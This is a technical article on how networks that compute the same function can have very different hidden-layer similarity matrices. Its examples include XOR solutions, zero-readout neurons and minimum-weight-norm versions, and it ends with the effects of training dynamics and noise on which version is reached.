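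| Scale of the extra neuron | Its weight in the RSM | Correlation with the original network | Correlation with the network that computes ReLU(x + 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absent | 0 | 1 | 0.34 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.998 | 0.39 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.47 | 0.99 |
| 10 | 100 | 0.34 | 1.00 |

All four rows describe networks that compute $|x|$ on every input. Even at an ordinary scale of 1, adding one neuron that doesn't affect the output makes the hidden layer look more like that of a network that computes a different function than like the original.

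A network can rely on an auxiliary feature. The network $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)-\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$ computes $x$, and removing either neuron would change its output. Yet the summed readout at 0 is 1 − 1 = 0, so both features are auxiliary. Other networks compute $x$ without them, such as $\mathrm{ReLU}(x+1)-\mathrm{ReLU}(-x-1)-\mathrm{ReLU}(1)$. In a ReLU network, a function that is a straight line has no essential features. Switching off a neuron and observing the output therefore tests whether this network relies on the neuron, not whether the function requires it.

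The RSM alone doesn't reveal the split either, because it contains only the sum. Finding the split requires the weights.

### Six ways to solve XOR

Theiss and colleagues illustrate the split with networks trained by gradient descent on XOR. The inputs are the four points with coordinates −1 or 1. The two points whose coordinates have opposite signs get label 1, and the other two get label 0. Each network has two hidden ReLU neurons and an output bias. Of 1,000 networks trained from random starting weights for 10 million steps each, 296 reached a loss below $10^{-12}$.

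To compare the 296 networks, they first removed the effects of rescaling and the order of the two neurons. A clustering algorithm then found six groups. A positive output means label 1. With $d=x_2-x_1$ and $s=x_1+x_2$, the typical member of each group computes the following, up to an overall scale.

| Type | Networks | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32 | 2 ReLU(d) − ReLU(d + 2) + 1 |
| 2 | 83 | ReLU(d) + ReLU(−d) − 1 |
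| 3 | 25 | 2 ReLU(−d) − ReLU(−d + 2) + 1 |
| 4 | 34 | ReLU(s + 2) − 2 ReLU(s) − 1 |
| 5 | 88 | 1 − ReLU(s) − ReLU(−s) |
| 6 | 34 | ReLU(−s + 2) − 2 ReLU(−s) − 1 |

Type 2 is the $|x|$ network applied to the difference of the coordinates. Types 1 to 3 form one family, which depends only on $d$, and types 4 to 6 form another, which depends only on $s$. All six types output 1 or −1 with the correct sign on the four training points, but the two families compute different functions. For example, at the origin the first family outputs −1 and the second outputs 1.

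Theiss and colleagues report that RSMs from opposite families are nearly uncorrelated. For the typical members of types 1 and 4, the correlation works out at −0.03. So far this is unsurprising, since the functions differ. But now add a third neuron, $\mathrm{ReLU}(3s+6)$, to the type 1 network and give it a readout of 0. The RSM entries for each pair of points are:

| Pair of points | Type 1 | Type 4 | Type 1 with the extra neuron |
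|---|---|---|---|
| (−1, −1) and (1, −1) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (−1, −1) and (−1, 1) | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| (−1, −1) and (1, 1) | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| (1, −1) and (−1, 1) | 0 | 4 | 36 |
| (1, −1) and (1, 1) | 0 | 8 | 72 |
| (−1, 1) and (1, 1) | 8 | 8 | 80 |

The last column has a correlation of 0.08 with the first, although those two networks give the same output for every input in the plane. It has a correlation of 0.99 with the second, whose network gives a different output even at the origin. Theiss and colleagues build their example in a similar way. They add a neuron with readout 0 to one solution, duplicate it and rescale both copies until the RSM resembles that of a solution from the other family.

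Types 1 and 3 provide another example, without an added neuron. Both compute $|d|-1$ when $d$ is between −2 and 2, so they agree on the entire square whose corners are the training points, but the correlation between their RSMs is −0.66. The two networks aren't strictly equivalent, because they differ outside the square.

The measure is undefined for the two most common types, 2 and 5, which account for 171 of the 296 networks. In the table, each neuron in these types is active on only one of the four points. Every RSM entry above the diagonal is therefore 0, and a correlation with a constant list isn't defined.

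The experiment is very small, and Theiss and colleagues say that a different optimiser or initialisation might lead to other solutions. Training by itself found networks that solve the same task with different functions and different RSMs, but the pairs with exactly the same function and unrelated RSMs came from adding neurons by hand.

### More neurons, wider range

The type 1 network also shows how this freedom depends on width. With two hidden neurons, the only function-preserving changes are reordering and rescaling. One neuron is active on only one point, so it never affects the RSM entries above the diagonal. Rescaling the other multiplies all of these entries by the same number. The correlation with any reference RSM is therefore fixed, and with type 4 it is always −0.03. With three neurons, the correlation with type 4 can be anything from −0.03 to just below 1, because we can give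 the neuron that takes $s$ as input any scale.

Networks that compute the same function can differ in how strongly their hidden-layer RSMs correlate with a reference RSM, such as one from a brain recording. Both RSMs are computed on the same fixed set of probe inputs, the inputs on which the hidden layer is recorded. Theiss and colleagues prove that, for ReLU and the other activations that allow positive rescaling, the range of possible correlations grows with every added neuron until it reaches a final limit. The range never shrinks, because a neuron with all its weights at zero can be added without changing anything.

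The best correlation grows steadily with width because an RSM is a sum of contributions from single neurons. Suppose the best correlation at the present width is 0.6 and some much wider version achieves 0.9. At least one neuron's contribution to the wider version's RSM must then raise the correlation when a suitable amount of it is added to an RSM close to the current best. If none did, their sum couldn't raise it either. Adding a single neuron with that feature and a readout of 0 is therefore enough to raise the correlation above 0.6.

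The final limits don't depend on the function. If networks $A$ and $B$ have the same activation function but compute different functions, we can add all of $B$'s hidden neurons to $A$ with readouts of 0 and scale them up until they dominate the RSM. Network $A$ still computes its own function, but its RSM is as close to a multiple of $B$'s as we like. Every function therefore allows the same similarities, provided the layer is wide enough. If the reference is the RSM of a network with the same activation, the upper limit is always 1.

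The upper limit can be lower for a reference from elsewhere, as in the $|x|$ network. A ReLU neuron that is active on all four inputs −2, −1, 1 and 2 has activities proportional to $b-2$, $b-1$, $b+1$ and $b+2$ for some $b$, or to the same numbers in reverse order. In those units, it adds $b^2-4$ to the entry for the pair −2 and 2, and an average of $b^2+2$ to the entries for the two neighbouring pairs, −2 with −1 and 1 with 2. A neuron that is silent on −2 or on 2 adds nothing to the first entry, and a constant neuron adds the same amount to all three. So in a ReLU layer of any width with this one input, the entry for −2 and 2 is at most the average of the entries for the neighbouring pairs.

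The network's outputs have the opposite pattern. They are 2, 1, 1 and 2, so their inner products are 4 for the outer pair and 2 for each neighbouring pair. No hidden layer of this kind can have an RSM that correlates perfectly with the output RSM.

### When any similarity is possible

Such obstacles vanish when the probe inputs are affinely independent. This means that no input is a weighted sum of the others with weights that add up to 1. Three points in a plane meet the condition unless they lie on a line, and in general $P$ inputs with $N_i$ coordinates nearly always meet it if $P\le N_i+1$. Ten different images with 784 pixels each should pass easily. Theiss and colleagues prove that in this case correlations arbitrarily close to 1 and to −1 are available for every function and every reference, with at most

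$$\frac{P(P-1)}{2}-1$$

neurons beyond the minimum. For $P=10$ that is 44.

A simple construction explains the number.

1. A neuron has 784 incoming weights and a bias, and only ten images to deal with. Affine independence guarantees that some choice of weights gives it any ten sums we want. A ReLU neuron can therefore have activity 1 on two chosen images and 0 on the other eight.
2. Above the diagonal, the RSM contribution of such a neuron has a single nonzero entry, the one for its pair of images. There are 45 pairs. With one neuron for each pair, all with readout 0, we can add any nonnegative number to each entry separately.
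3. A correlation doesn't change if we add the same constant to all the entries of the reference. We can shift the reference so that its smallest entry is 0, and then that pair needs no neuron. This leaves 44.
4. Scaling up all 44 neurons together makes the original network's contribution negligible, and the correlation approaches 1. Starting instead from the reference with all its signs reversed gives a correlation that approaches −1.

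The upper bound on the number of extra neurons grows quickly with the number of probe inputs, and for 100 images it is 4,949. But a single extra neuron may be enough, as the XOR example shows.

Theiss and colleagues use this result to challenge Cao and Yamins's proposal that different networks often develop similar representations because harder functions allow fewer implementations. The range of possible RSMs need not narrow as tasks get harder if the network has enough spare neurons, and harder tasks usually go with larger models. The observed similarity must then have some other source, such as the way training selects among the possible implementations. This objection seems right if the principle is about functions alone, but it doesn't show how often training produces neurons like the 44 above, which serve only to imitate a reference.

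### Elephants in a digit classifier

Braun and colleagues tried to reshape the hidden layer of a more realistic network, a ReLU classifier with 1,024 hidden neurons. They trained it on 50,000 MNIST images, starting from small weights, and then altered it in two ways, each of which preserves different properties.

The first alteration kept the predicted label of every training image the same, but the outputs that determine those labels could change, and so could the labels of images outside the training set. Under this constraint, an optimisation method changed the weights so that the activity of the 1,024 neurons on 1,024 of the training images, viewed as a picture, shows two elephants.

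This picture was harder to produce than the one in the linear network. Each neuron has 784 incoming weights and a bias, too few to set its activity freely on 1,024 images. The loose condition on the outputs helps, and so does ReLU, because wherever the picture is blank the neuron's sum only has to be negative rather than match an exact value. The two elephants are good evidence that correct labels only weakly constrain what a hidden layer looks like, but they aren't evidence about networks with the same function.

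The second alteration preserves the function exactly. Braun and colleagues used changes from the catalogue, including rescaling neurons, duplicating neurons and halving their readouts, and adding neurons with random incoming weights and readouts of 0. The resulting RSM is different and no longer depends on the task alone, but it does not show an elephant. Duplicating every neuron, or scaling every neuron by the same factor, only multiplies the whole RSM by a constant, so a new pattern has to come from the added neurons or from unequal scaling.

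They also list a weaker change, altering the incoming weights only in directions that no training image contains, such as the weights from a pixel that is always blank. As in the earlier linear example with a single training input, this doesn't affect the hidden activity on the training data, so it can't have contributed to the new RSM.

The 1,024 probe images can't be affinely independent because each has only 784 pixels, so the theorem about correlations near 1 and −1 doesn't cover this network. The exact changes also can't erase the features its function needs, and could only mask them with larger ones. Both alterations were deliberate. Training from small weights produced a network whose RSM Braun and colleagues describe as specific to the task.

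## Picking out one version by the size of its weights

The linear network with entries 5, 2, 2 and 1 copies two numbers just as well as one whose matrices leave their input unchanged, but its squared weights add up to 68 instead of 4. If we keep only the equivalent versions with the smallest sum of squared weights, the hidden layer can vary much less, and often only one RSM remains. This matters for a trained network only if training ends near such a version.

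### Balancing one neuron

Let $p$ be the length of a ReLU neuron's vector of incoming weights and bias, and $r$ the length of its readout vector. Positive rescaling multiplies $p$ by a number and divides $r$ by the same number, so the product $pr$ stays the same. Since

$$p^2+r^2=(p-r)^2+2pr\ge 2pr,$$

the sum of squares is smallest when $p=r$. Each neuron of the $|x|$ network has $p=r=1$ and costs 2. Scaled up tenfold, a neuron costs 100.01.

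We can also penalize hidden activity instead of incoming weights. The penalty is then smallest when the feature is as long as the readout vector. On the inputs −2, −1, 1 and 2, the first neuron's feature (0, 0, 1, 2) has length $\sqrt5$, so its incoming weight has to fall to about 0.67 and its readout rise to about 1.50. Both rules fix a neuron's scale, but at different values.

### Four families of linear solutions

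Braun and colleagues sort the solutions of a two-layer linear network into four families. All four fit the training data as well as any linear map can, provided the hidden layer is at least as wide as the narrower of the input and output. If the earlier network $a(w_1x_1+w_2x_2)$ has one training example, with input (2, 0) and correct output 4, a perfect fit requires $aw_1=2$. With only one training input, the RSM is a single number, $4w_1^2$.

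| Family | What it also minimises | Weights in the example | RSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | Nothing | aw₁ = 2, any w₂ | Any positive number |
| Least-squares | Squared entries of the whole map W₂W₁ | aw₁ = 2, w₂ = 0 | Any positive number |
| Minimum-representation-norm | Squared hidden activity on the training inputs plus squared readout weights | w₁ = 1 and a = 2 (or both negative), any w₂ | 4 |
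| Minimum-weight-norm | Squared weights of both layers | w₁ = a = √2 (or both negative), w₂ = 0 | 8 |

The minimum-weight-norm family is a subset of the least-squares family, which is a subset of the general family. The minimum-representation-norm family only partly overlaps with the least-squares family, because a weight that no training input reaches doesn't affect the hidden activity, so it can have any value.

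To see why the RSM is unique in the last two families, we can split the map $W_2W_1$ into its singular directions. Each of these takes one input direction, multiplies it by a number $s_i$ and sends it to one output direction. A solution can stretch the hidden activity along a singular direction by a factor $k_i$ if the readout shrinks by the same factor. Starting from equal shares, the two layers then cost

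$$s_i\left(k_i^2+\frac{1}{k_i^2}\right)\ge 2s_i,$$

with equality at $k_i=1$. This is the balance condition again, now for a direction instead of a neuron. Hidden activity from irrelevant inputs only adds to the cost, so it disappears. The remaining freedom is to rotate or reflect the hidden activity, which leaves the RSM unchanged. The same argument works for the representation norm, with hidden activity in place of incoming weights.

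Giving each layer the same total squared weight is not enough to balance the singular directions. In the copying network whose squared weights sum to 68, each layer contributes exactly 34, but the singular directions are badly out of balance, in opposite ways.

The minimum-representation-norm RSM depends only on the network's outputs, while the minimum-weight-norm RSM also depends on the inputs. The first is the matrix square root of the table of inner products between the outputs on the training inputs, meaning the matrix with no negative eigenvalues that gives the table when multiplied by itself. (In the example, the output is 4, its square is 16, and the RSM is 4.) In the task with 16 items, Braun and colleagues found that the first kind of RSM followed the hierarchy, while the second mixed the hierarchy with the similarities between the random input vectors. Two networks with the same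 function can therefore have different RSMs, even when each has the only RSM that its rule allows.

Braun and colleagues state that the two families coincide if the inputs are whitened, so that different coordinates are uncorrelated and each has an average square of 1. Under this definition, the representations can still differ in scale. Suppose the training inputs are 1, 1, −1 and −1, and the correct output is $2x$. The representation rule gives weights of 1 and 2, while the weight rule gives $\sqrt2$ and $\sqrt2$. One RSM is exactly twice the other, so their correlation is 1.

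### The smallest ReLU networks

For ReLU networks with one hidden layer, Theiss and colleagues prove a lower bound on the sum of squares of every version that the catalogue of function-preserving changes can reach. If $\boldsymbol\beta_q$ is the summed readout of hyperplane $q$, as defined earlier, the bound is

$$2\sum_q\|\boldsymbol\beta_q\|.$$

The proof shows that the weights with the smallest sum of squares meet three conditions. First, any neuron that isn't on an essential hyperplane has all its weights equal to zero, since nonzero weights would add to the sum. Second, each remaining neuron is balanced. Third, neurons on the same hyperplane don't cancel each other, because the lengths of vectors add up to the length of their sum only if the vectors all point the same way.

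The $|x|$ network has one essential hyperplane, with a summed readout of 2, so the bound is 4. The usual two-neuron version reaches this bound with four weights of size 1.

| Change to the usual network | Sum of squares |
|---|---|
| None | 4 |
| First neuron scaled up by 10 | 102.01 |
| Extra neuron ReLU(x + 3) with readout 0 | 14 |
| First neuron split into copies with readouts 0.3 and 0.7, each then balanced | 4 |
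| First neuron split into copies with readouts 5 and −4, each then balanced | 20 |

The fourth row shows that more than one set of weights can tie for the smallest. But the RSM stays the same, because the two copies contribute 0.3 and 0.7 times the original neuron's share.

In general, if a network reaches the bound, its RSM is

$$\mathrm{RSM}=\sum_q\|\boldsymbol\beta_q\|\,M_q,\qquad M_q=t_q\,\mathbf f_q\mathbf f_q^{\top}+(1-t_q)\,\mathbf g_q\mathbf g_q^{\top}.$$

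Here $\mathbf f_q$ and $\mathbf g_q$ are the features of two neurons that have their crease on hyperplane $q$ and face opposite ways. Each neuron's incoming weights and bias, taken together, have length 1. The number $t_q$, between 0 and 1, is the share of the summed readout from neurons facing the same way as the first. No auxiliary features remain, and the summed readout that shapes the function also sets the weight of each essential feature. For $|x|$, the linear remainder is zero, so $t_q=\tfrac12$ and the formula gives the RSM of the usual network.

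A feature's weight in the RSM depends on where it bends the function as well as how much, because the bias counts towards the sum of squares. A neuron that changes the slope by 1 at $x=10$ needs a bias ten times as large as its incoming weight. When the sum of squares is minimized, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x-10)$ therefore has about a tenth of the weight of $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ in the RSM, although both bend the function equally. Measuring the inputs from a different zero point would change these proportions.

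### When the RSM is unique

The formula applies only if neurons on the essential hyperplanes can produce the whole function without cancelling. This fails for $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)+3x$. Its slope changes from 3 to 4 at zero, so the summed readout is 1 and the bound is 2. But two neurons whose readouts sum to 1 without cancelling can only produce slopes between −1 and 1. The two-neuron network $4\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x)-3\,\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$ computes the function, but its squared weights sum to 14 after balancing, and the formula doesn't give its RSM.

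If the network can reach the bound, only the directions of its neurons remain to be determined. Theiss and colleagues prove that the shares $t_q$ are unique if the matrices $\boldsymbol\beta_q\bar{\mathbf w}_q^\top$ are linearly independent, where $\bar{\mathbf w}_q$ is the vector of incoming weights and bias behind $\mathbf f_q$. The RSM is then the same at every width that can reach the bound. All six typical XOR solutions meet this condition when the output bias is held fixed. If we add the neuron that raised the type 1 network's correlation with type 4 to 0.99 and then minimise the weights, the correlation returns to −0.03.

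The condition is most restrictive for networks with few inputs and outputs, because at most $N_o(N_i+1)$ such matrices can be independent, where $N_i$ is the number of inputs and $N_o$ the number of outputs. A function with one input and one output can therefore have only two corners. A digit classifier with 784 inputs and 10 outputs can have up to 7,850 hyperplanes, more than enough for 1,024 neurons. The condition is stricter than necessary. The function $\mathrm{ReLU}(x+1)+\mathrm{ReLU}(x)+\mathrm{ReLU}(x-1)$ has three corners, but its RSM is still unique because turning any of its neurons around would push another neuron's share above 1.

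For the tent function, minimizing the weight norm still leaves the RSM ambiguous. The three neurons that compute the function can all flip together, and both versions have the same minimum sum of squared weights, $4+4\sqrt2\approx9.66$. With three to five neurons, there are two minimum-weight-norm RSMs. With six or more, the network can combine both versions in any proportion, which gives a continuous range of RSMs. The entry for the input 2 with itself can then be anything from 0 to about 15.1.

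Counting hidden activity can settle this case, but the answer then depends on the probe inputs. The tent network with the smallest penalty is the one that is silent on 3 and 4 when the probe inputs are −2, 3 and 4, but it is the other version when they are 2, −3 and −4. There may also be no smallest penalty. Theiss and colleagues give the example of $\mathrm{ReLU}(x-2)$ with probe inputs −1, 0 and 1. The neuron is silent on all three, so we can keep increasing its incoming weights and shrinking its readout, and the penalty approaches zero without ever reaching it.

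### Training with weight decay

Weight decay is the most direct way to favour small weights in training. It adds $\lambda/2$ times the sum of squared parameters, as a penalty, to the loss (the measure of error that training reduces). If training reaches the lowest possible value of loss plus penalty, the resulting network is a minimum-weight-norm version of the function it computes, because an equivalent network of the same width with a smaller weight norm would have the same loss and a lower penalty.

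However, the penalty also changes the function a little. Suppose a neuron's product $pr$ should be 1, and the loss is half the squared difference from 1. After balancing, the penalty is $\lambda pr$, so the best product is $1-\lambda$.

Training may not reach the lowest point, but some of the conclusions hold at any stationary point. Rescaling a neuron doesn't change the loss, so at a stationary point it can't change the penalty to first order either, which requires $p=r$. A neuron with readout 0 must therefore have incoming weights of 0. Copies that face the same way can't cancel, because the loss pushes their readouts in the same direction and only the decay opposes it. Training could still stop with more neurons than the network needs, or with neurons on different hyperplanes that partly cancel.

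Reaching balance can take a long time. Each step of gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ shrinks the difference $p^2-r^2$ by a fraction of about $2\eta\lambda$. With $\eta=0.1$ and $\lambda=0.0001$, the difference halves about every 35,000 steps. Many training recipes leave the biases out of the penalty, in which case only the incoming weights, without the biases, have to balance the readout.

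A penalty can also act only on the imbalance between a neuron's incoming and outgoing weights. *Scale redundancy and soft gauge fixing in positively homogeneous neural networks* (2026) describes each ReLU neuron by two numbers, one that rescaling doesn't change and one that measures this imbalance on a logarithmic scale. Penalising the second number changes the lengths of the two weight vectors but not their directions. When the loss doesn't affect the imbalance, the penalty makes it decay exponentially. Unlike ordinary weight decay, this penalty doesn't conflict with fitting the data, because every function the network can compute can be written with balanced weights.

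### Small initial weights

Without weight decay, the starting weights have a lasting effect. A ReLU neuron's rescaling symmetry leads to this in three steps.

1. Increase the incoming weights and bias $\bar{\mathbf w}$ by a tiny fraction and decrease the readout $\mathbf a$ by the same fraction. The loss $L$ doesn't change, so
$$\bar{\mathbf w}\cdot\frac{\partial L}{\partial\bar{\mathbf w}}=\mathbf a\cdot\frac{\partial L}{\partial\mathbf a}.$$
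2. Under gradient flow, an idealised version of gradient descent with infinitely small steps, $p^2$ changes at a rate of −2 times the left side, and $r^2$ at a rate of −2 times the right side.
3. The difference $D=p^2-r^2$ therefore never changes.

If a neuron starts with $p$ and $r$ both below 0.01, then $|D|$ stays below 0.0001, and the neuron is almost perfectly balanced if $pr$ grows to 1. Common starting weights are larger. Suppose a network has 784 inputs, 1,024 hidden neurons and 10 outputs, and each weight is drawn at random with a variance of 1 divided by the number of inputs to its layer. A typical hidden neuron then starts with $p^2\approx1$ and $r^2\approx0.01$, so $D\approx0.99$. If $pr$ ends up at 0.1, the neuron's incoming weight vector is still about ten times as long as its readout vector. If the readout falls to 0, $p^2$ remains at about 0.99, and the RSM still includes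 a feature that has no effect on the output.

Small initial weights prevent this, since a neuron with readout 0 has $p^2=D$. They don't rule out neurons that cancel. They also don't determine which way the tent network's neurons face, because both versions can be perfectly balanced.

For two-layer linear networks the conservation law is stronger. Gradient flow preserves the whole matrix

$$W_1W_1^\top-W_2^\top W_2.$$

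If this matrix is zero, every singular direction is balanced and the weights have the smallest norm of any weights that compute the same map. For the copying network with entries 5, 2, 2 and 1, the matrix has entries of 24 and −24, so gradient flow from small weights can't reach that network. Small weights also stay small in input directions absent from the training data. So if gradient flow from very small weights reaches a perfect fit, it ends close to a minimum-weight-norm solution. Training can't start from exactly zero, because all the gradients would be zero.

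Some symmetries have no conserved quantity. Gegenfurtner, Grillo and Montúfar (2026), in *The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks*, study networks with two hidden layers. A neuron in the second hidden layer receives no negative inputs, so if its weights and bias aren't negative either, it never switches off and acts like a linear neuron. The paper shows that the extra symmetries of such neurons lead to conserved quantities. But other symmetries arise only because later layers hide part of what the first layer does, and those have none. Knowing the balance at the start of training therefore doesn't help predict where the network ends up along these symmetries.

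### Finite steps and gradient noise

Actual training takes steps of finite size, and the difference between layers can then drift. *Conservation Law Breaking at the Edge of Stability* (2026) gives the exact change in one step of gradient descent. If $C$ is the squared norm of one layer minus that of the layer before it, and $G_2$ and $G_1$ are the gradients of the two layers, then

$$C_{\text{new}}=C+\eta^2\left(\|G_2\|^2-\|G_1\|^2\right).$$

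The terms proportional to $\eta$ cancel, for the same reason as in gradient flow. With one input and one output, a neuron has a single incoming weight $p$ and a single readout weight $r$. The gradient for each weight is proportional to the other weight, so if $p$ is larger, $r$ takes the larger step and the imbalance shrinks.

In full-batch gradient descent, this drift stops once the network fits the data and the gradients vanish. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) computes each step from a small random batch of examples. If the gradients differ between examples, the batch gradients keep fluctuating, and the drift along the symmetry continues after the average loss has settled. *Parameter Symmetry and Noise Equilibrium of Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2024) calls the point where such a drift stops a noise equilibrium.

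This equilibrium need not have the smallest weights. Take one linear hidden neuron with $d$ independent inputs that average 0 and have an average square of 1, and suppose the correct outputs contain random errors with variance $\nu$. The network has learned the right average output, and each step uses one example. The average squared gradient is then $\nu dr^2$ for the incoming weights and $\nu p^2$ for the readout. The drift stops when these are equal, at

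$$p=\sqrt d\,r.$$

With 100 inputs, the incoming weights end up ten times as long as the readout.

Weight decay pulls the other way. Including both effects gives, to a good approximation,

$$\frac{p^2}{r^2}=\frac{2\lambda+\eta\nu d}{2\lambda+\eta\nu}.$$

With $d=100$, $\lambda=0.001$, $\eta=0.1$ and $\nu=0.01$, the incoming weights are about 5.8 times as long as the readout. Changing only the learning rate would change this ratio, and therefore the hidden layer's scale, even if the function stayed the same.

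*Learning the identity* (2026) derives the same kind of condition for linear networks of any depth that copy their input. It considers a term proportional to the learning rate and to the summed squares of the batch gradients. At any local minimum of this term among networks that copy perfectly, neighbouring layers have equal expected squared gradients. The single neuron shows that this condition is different from equal squared weights.

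For some weights, such as those just before batch normalisation, there is no smallest version at all, because we can shrink them as much as we like without changing anything else. According to *Finite-step statistical mechanics of scale-invariant learning* (2026), decay and gradient noise together set the length of such weights. A change in length doesn't affect the loss, so the gradient is perpendicular to the weights, and by Pythagoras's theorem every gradient step makes them longer. If decay removes a fraction $\gamma$ of the length in each step, the two effects balance when

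$$(2\gamma-\gamma^2)\,\mathbb E[\text{length}^2]=\eta^2\,\mathbb E\|G\|^2,$$

where $\mathbb E$ is an average over steps and $G$ the batch gradient for these weights. Their length therefore depends on how the network was trained, and normalisation keeps it from affecting the hidden activity.

### Input noise during training

Input noise can't distinguish equivalent networks after training, but during training it can affect which network results. Alleman, Lindsey and Fusi (2024), in *Task Structure and Nonlinearity Jointly Determine Learned Representational Geometry*, tested this using networks with one hidden layer and four clusters of inputs, two for each label. They varied how easily a straight boundary could separate the labels, from XOR, where no straight boundary can, to four equidistant clusters. They also varied the noise around the cluster centres during training, but examined the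 hidden layer at a fixed noise level.

With little training noise, tanh layers mostly reflected the labels, except in tasks close to XOR, while ReLU layers kept more of the arrangement of the inputs. As the noise increased, tanh layers switched sharply to preserving the input arrangement, and the switch took more noise when the labels were easier to separate. ReLU layers changed much less, although modest noise made them reflect the labels somewhat more.

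Alleman and colleagues attribute the difference to which inputs a neuron learns from. A ReLU neuron gets no gradient from inputs for which it outputs zero, so it tends to specialise in the clusters that activate it at the start of training. A tanh neuron can learn from all four clusters and usually picks up the direction that separates the labels, unless noise makes that direction too hard to find.

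These experiments don't show that training selects among equivalent networks by the size of their weights. In the main experiments the readout weights were fixed at 1 or −1, so one layer's weights couldn't be scaled up while the other's were scaled down to compensate, though Alleman and colleagues report that the qualitative results don't depend on this. Networks trained with different amounts of noise may also compute different functions. The result is better evidence that the activation function and the training data shape a representation than that noise determines which of several equivalent networks training produces.

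### Networks of practical size

The exact results cover the smallest equivalent versions, stationary points under weight decay, and gradient flow. People usually train large networks with Adam or a related method, which divides each weight's gradient by a running estimate of the gradient's size. The incoming and outgoing terms in the conservation law then no longer cancel, so starting with small weights doesn't guarantee balance between incoming and outgoing weights.

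Classification causes another difficulty because the usual loss has no minimum. In the XOR experiment, Theiss and colleagues required a loss below $10^{-12}$. A network with equally large outputs on all four points needs outputs of about 27.6 to get below that, and larger outputs would lower the loss further. Without weight decay, the function keeps changing as long as training continues, and so does its minimum-weight-norm version.

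The digit classifier that Braun and colleagues trained from small weights is the largest network in these studies. Its RSM follows the ten digit classes, which agrees with the theory. This is weak evidence that the network was near the version with the smallest weights, though, because an unbalanced network can also group its inputs by class.

Comparing the sum of $p^2+r^2$ over all neurons with the sum of $2pr$ shows whether a ReLU network with one hidden layer is balanced. If the first sum is much larger, rescaling alone would shrink the weights, and the sizes of the features partly reflect how training went. If the two sums are nearly equal, the neurons are balanced, but the network may still be far from its smallest version. For example, it may contain two balanced neurons with almost the same crease and large opposite readouts, which together contribute almost nothing to the output.

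## Calculating the effect of noise on equivalent networks

Scaling up one neuron of the $|x|$ network tenfold changes the neuron's weights and activity, but not the network's output. The original and rescaled networks can produce different outputs only if noise is added, and the effect depends on where it is added. For small noise, we can calculate the resulting error by hand.

### Input noise

Equivalent networks respond identically to input noise, so they are vulnerable to it at the same inputs. In the $|x|$ network at $x=0$, noise in either direction raises the output. If the noise is normally distributed, the average increase is 0.8 times its standard deviation. Rearranging the hidden neurons cannot prevent this.

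The same input noise can produce very different amounts of noise in the hidden layers of equivalent networks. If each input carries noise with variance $s^2$, the hidden-layer noise has a total variance of $34s^2$ in the linear network with entries 5, 2, 2 and 1 that copies two numbers, compared with $2s^2$ in the network whose matrices leave their input unchanged. But the first network's readout cancels most of its hidden-layer noise, so both networks have a total noise variance of $2s^2$ at the output.

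Noise can affect two networks differently if they agree only on the training data. Suppose a neuron has incoming weights (1, 0) and readout 1, and the second input was always 0 in training. Changing the incoming weights to (1, 5) changes no training output. But with noise of variance $s^2$ in each input, it raises the variance of the neuron's output, when the neuron is active, from $s^2$ to $(1^2+5^2)s^2=26s^2$.

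Braun and colleagues prove a general version for two-layer linear networks that fit their training data as well as a linear map can. Their loss is half the mean squared error. If each input coordinate carries independent noise with mean 0 and variance $\sigma_x^2$, the expected loss is

$$\frac{\sigma_x^2}{2}\|W_2W_1\|_F^2+c,$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F^2$ is the sum of a matrix's squared entries and $c$ is the loss without noise. Only the product of the two matrices matters, so the least-squares family, which minimises exactly this sum, is the only one that minimises the expected loss. That family includes the linear network whose hidden layer shows an elephant. Robustness to input noise therefore tells us nothing about whether a hidden layer reflects the task.

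The minimum-representation-norm family doesn't guarantee robustness of this kind. In the earlier network $a(w_1x_1+w_2x_2)$, trained on the single input (2, 0), members of this family have $w_1=1$ and $a=2$ (or both negative), but $w_2$ can take any value. The variance of the output noise is $4\sigma_x^2$ if $w_2=0$ and $104\sigma_x^2$ if $w_2=5$.

Braun and colleagues obtain a similar result for generalisation. Among linear networks that solve a task on one dataset, they look for those with the smallest error on a second dataset. These networks add a correction to the least-squares map in input directions absent from the first dataset. The correction changes the function but does not further constrain the hidden activity on the first dataset.

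### Parameter noise in a ReLU network

We can instead add independent noise, with mean 0 and a small standard deviation $s$, to each weight and bias. In a ReLU network with one hidden layer, we can calculate the resulting error for an input $\mathbf x$ in three steps.

1. Noise $\delta$ in a readout weight of neuron $j$ changes the output by $\delta h_j$, where $h_j$ is the neuron's activity. A larger activity magnifies the error.
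2. Noise in the incoming weights and bias of an active neuron changes its activity by an amount with variance $s^2(\|\mathbf x\|^2+1)$. The readout $\mathbf a_j$ then multiplies this change. A silent neuron stays silent if the noise is small enough, so it contributes nothing.
3. All these errors are independent and average zero, so their squares simply add up. For a network with $N_o$ outputs, the expected squared change of the output is approximately

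$$s^2\Big[N_o\|\mathbf h(\mathbf x)\|^2+(\|\mathbf x\|^2+1)\sum_{j\text{ active}}\|\mathbf a_j\|^2\Big].$$

The calculation ignores products of two noise terms, and it fails for inputs so close to a neuron's crease that the noise can switch the neuron on or off. If the network has no biases, the factor $\|\mathbf x\|^2+1$ becomes $\|\mathbf x\|^2$.

At $x=1$, only the first neuron of the $|x|$ network is active. With $s=0.01$, the usual version has an expected squared error of $0.0001\times(1+1)=0.0002$. If we scale the first neuron up by 10, its activity is 10 and its readout is 0.1, so the error becomes $0.0001\times(100+0.01)$, or about 0.01. Scaling it down by 10 gives the same error, because the readout is then 10 and magnifies noise in the incoming weight. In general, scaling the neuron by $c$ gives an error of $s^2(c^2+1/c^2)$, which is smallest at $c=1$.

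In this formula, $\|\mathbf h(\mathbf x)\|^2$ is the diagonal entry of the RSM for the input $\mathbf x$, so noise in the readout weights causes a total error, over all the inputs, proportional to the sum of the RSM's diagonal. The usual way of comparing RSMs is to correlate their off-diagonal entries, which don't appear in the formula. The correlation also ignores the overall scale of these entries, so two networks can have a correlation of 1 and still differ greatly in robustness. For example, scaling up every neuron tenfold makes the error from readout noise 100 times larger without changing the correlation.

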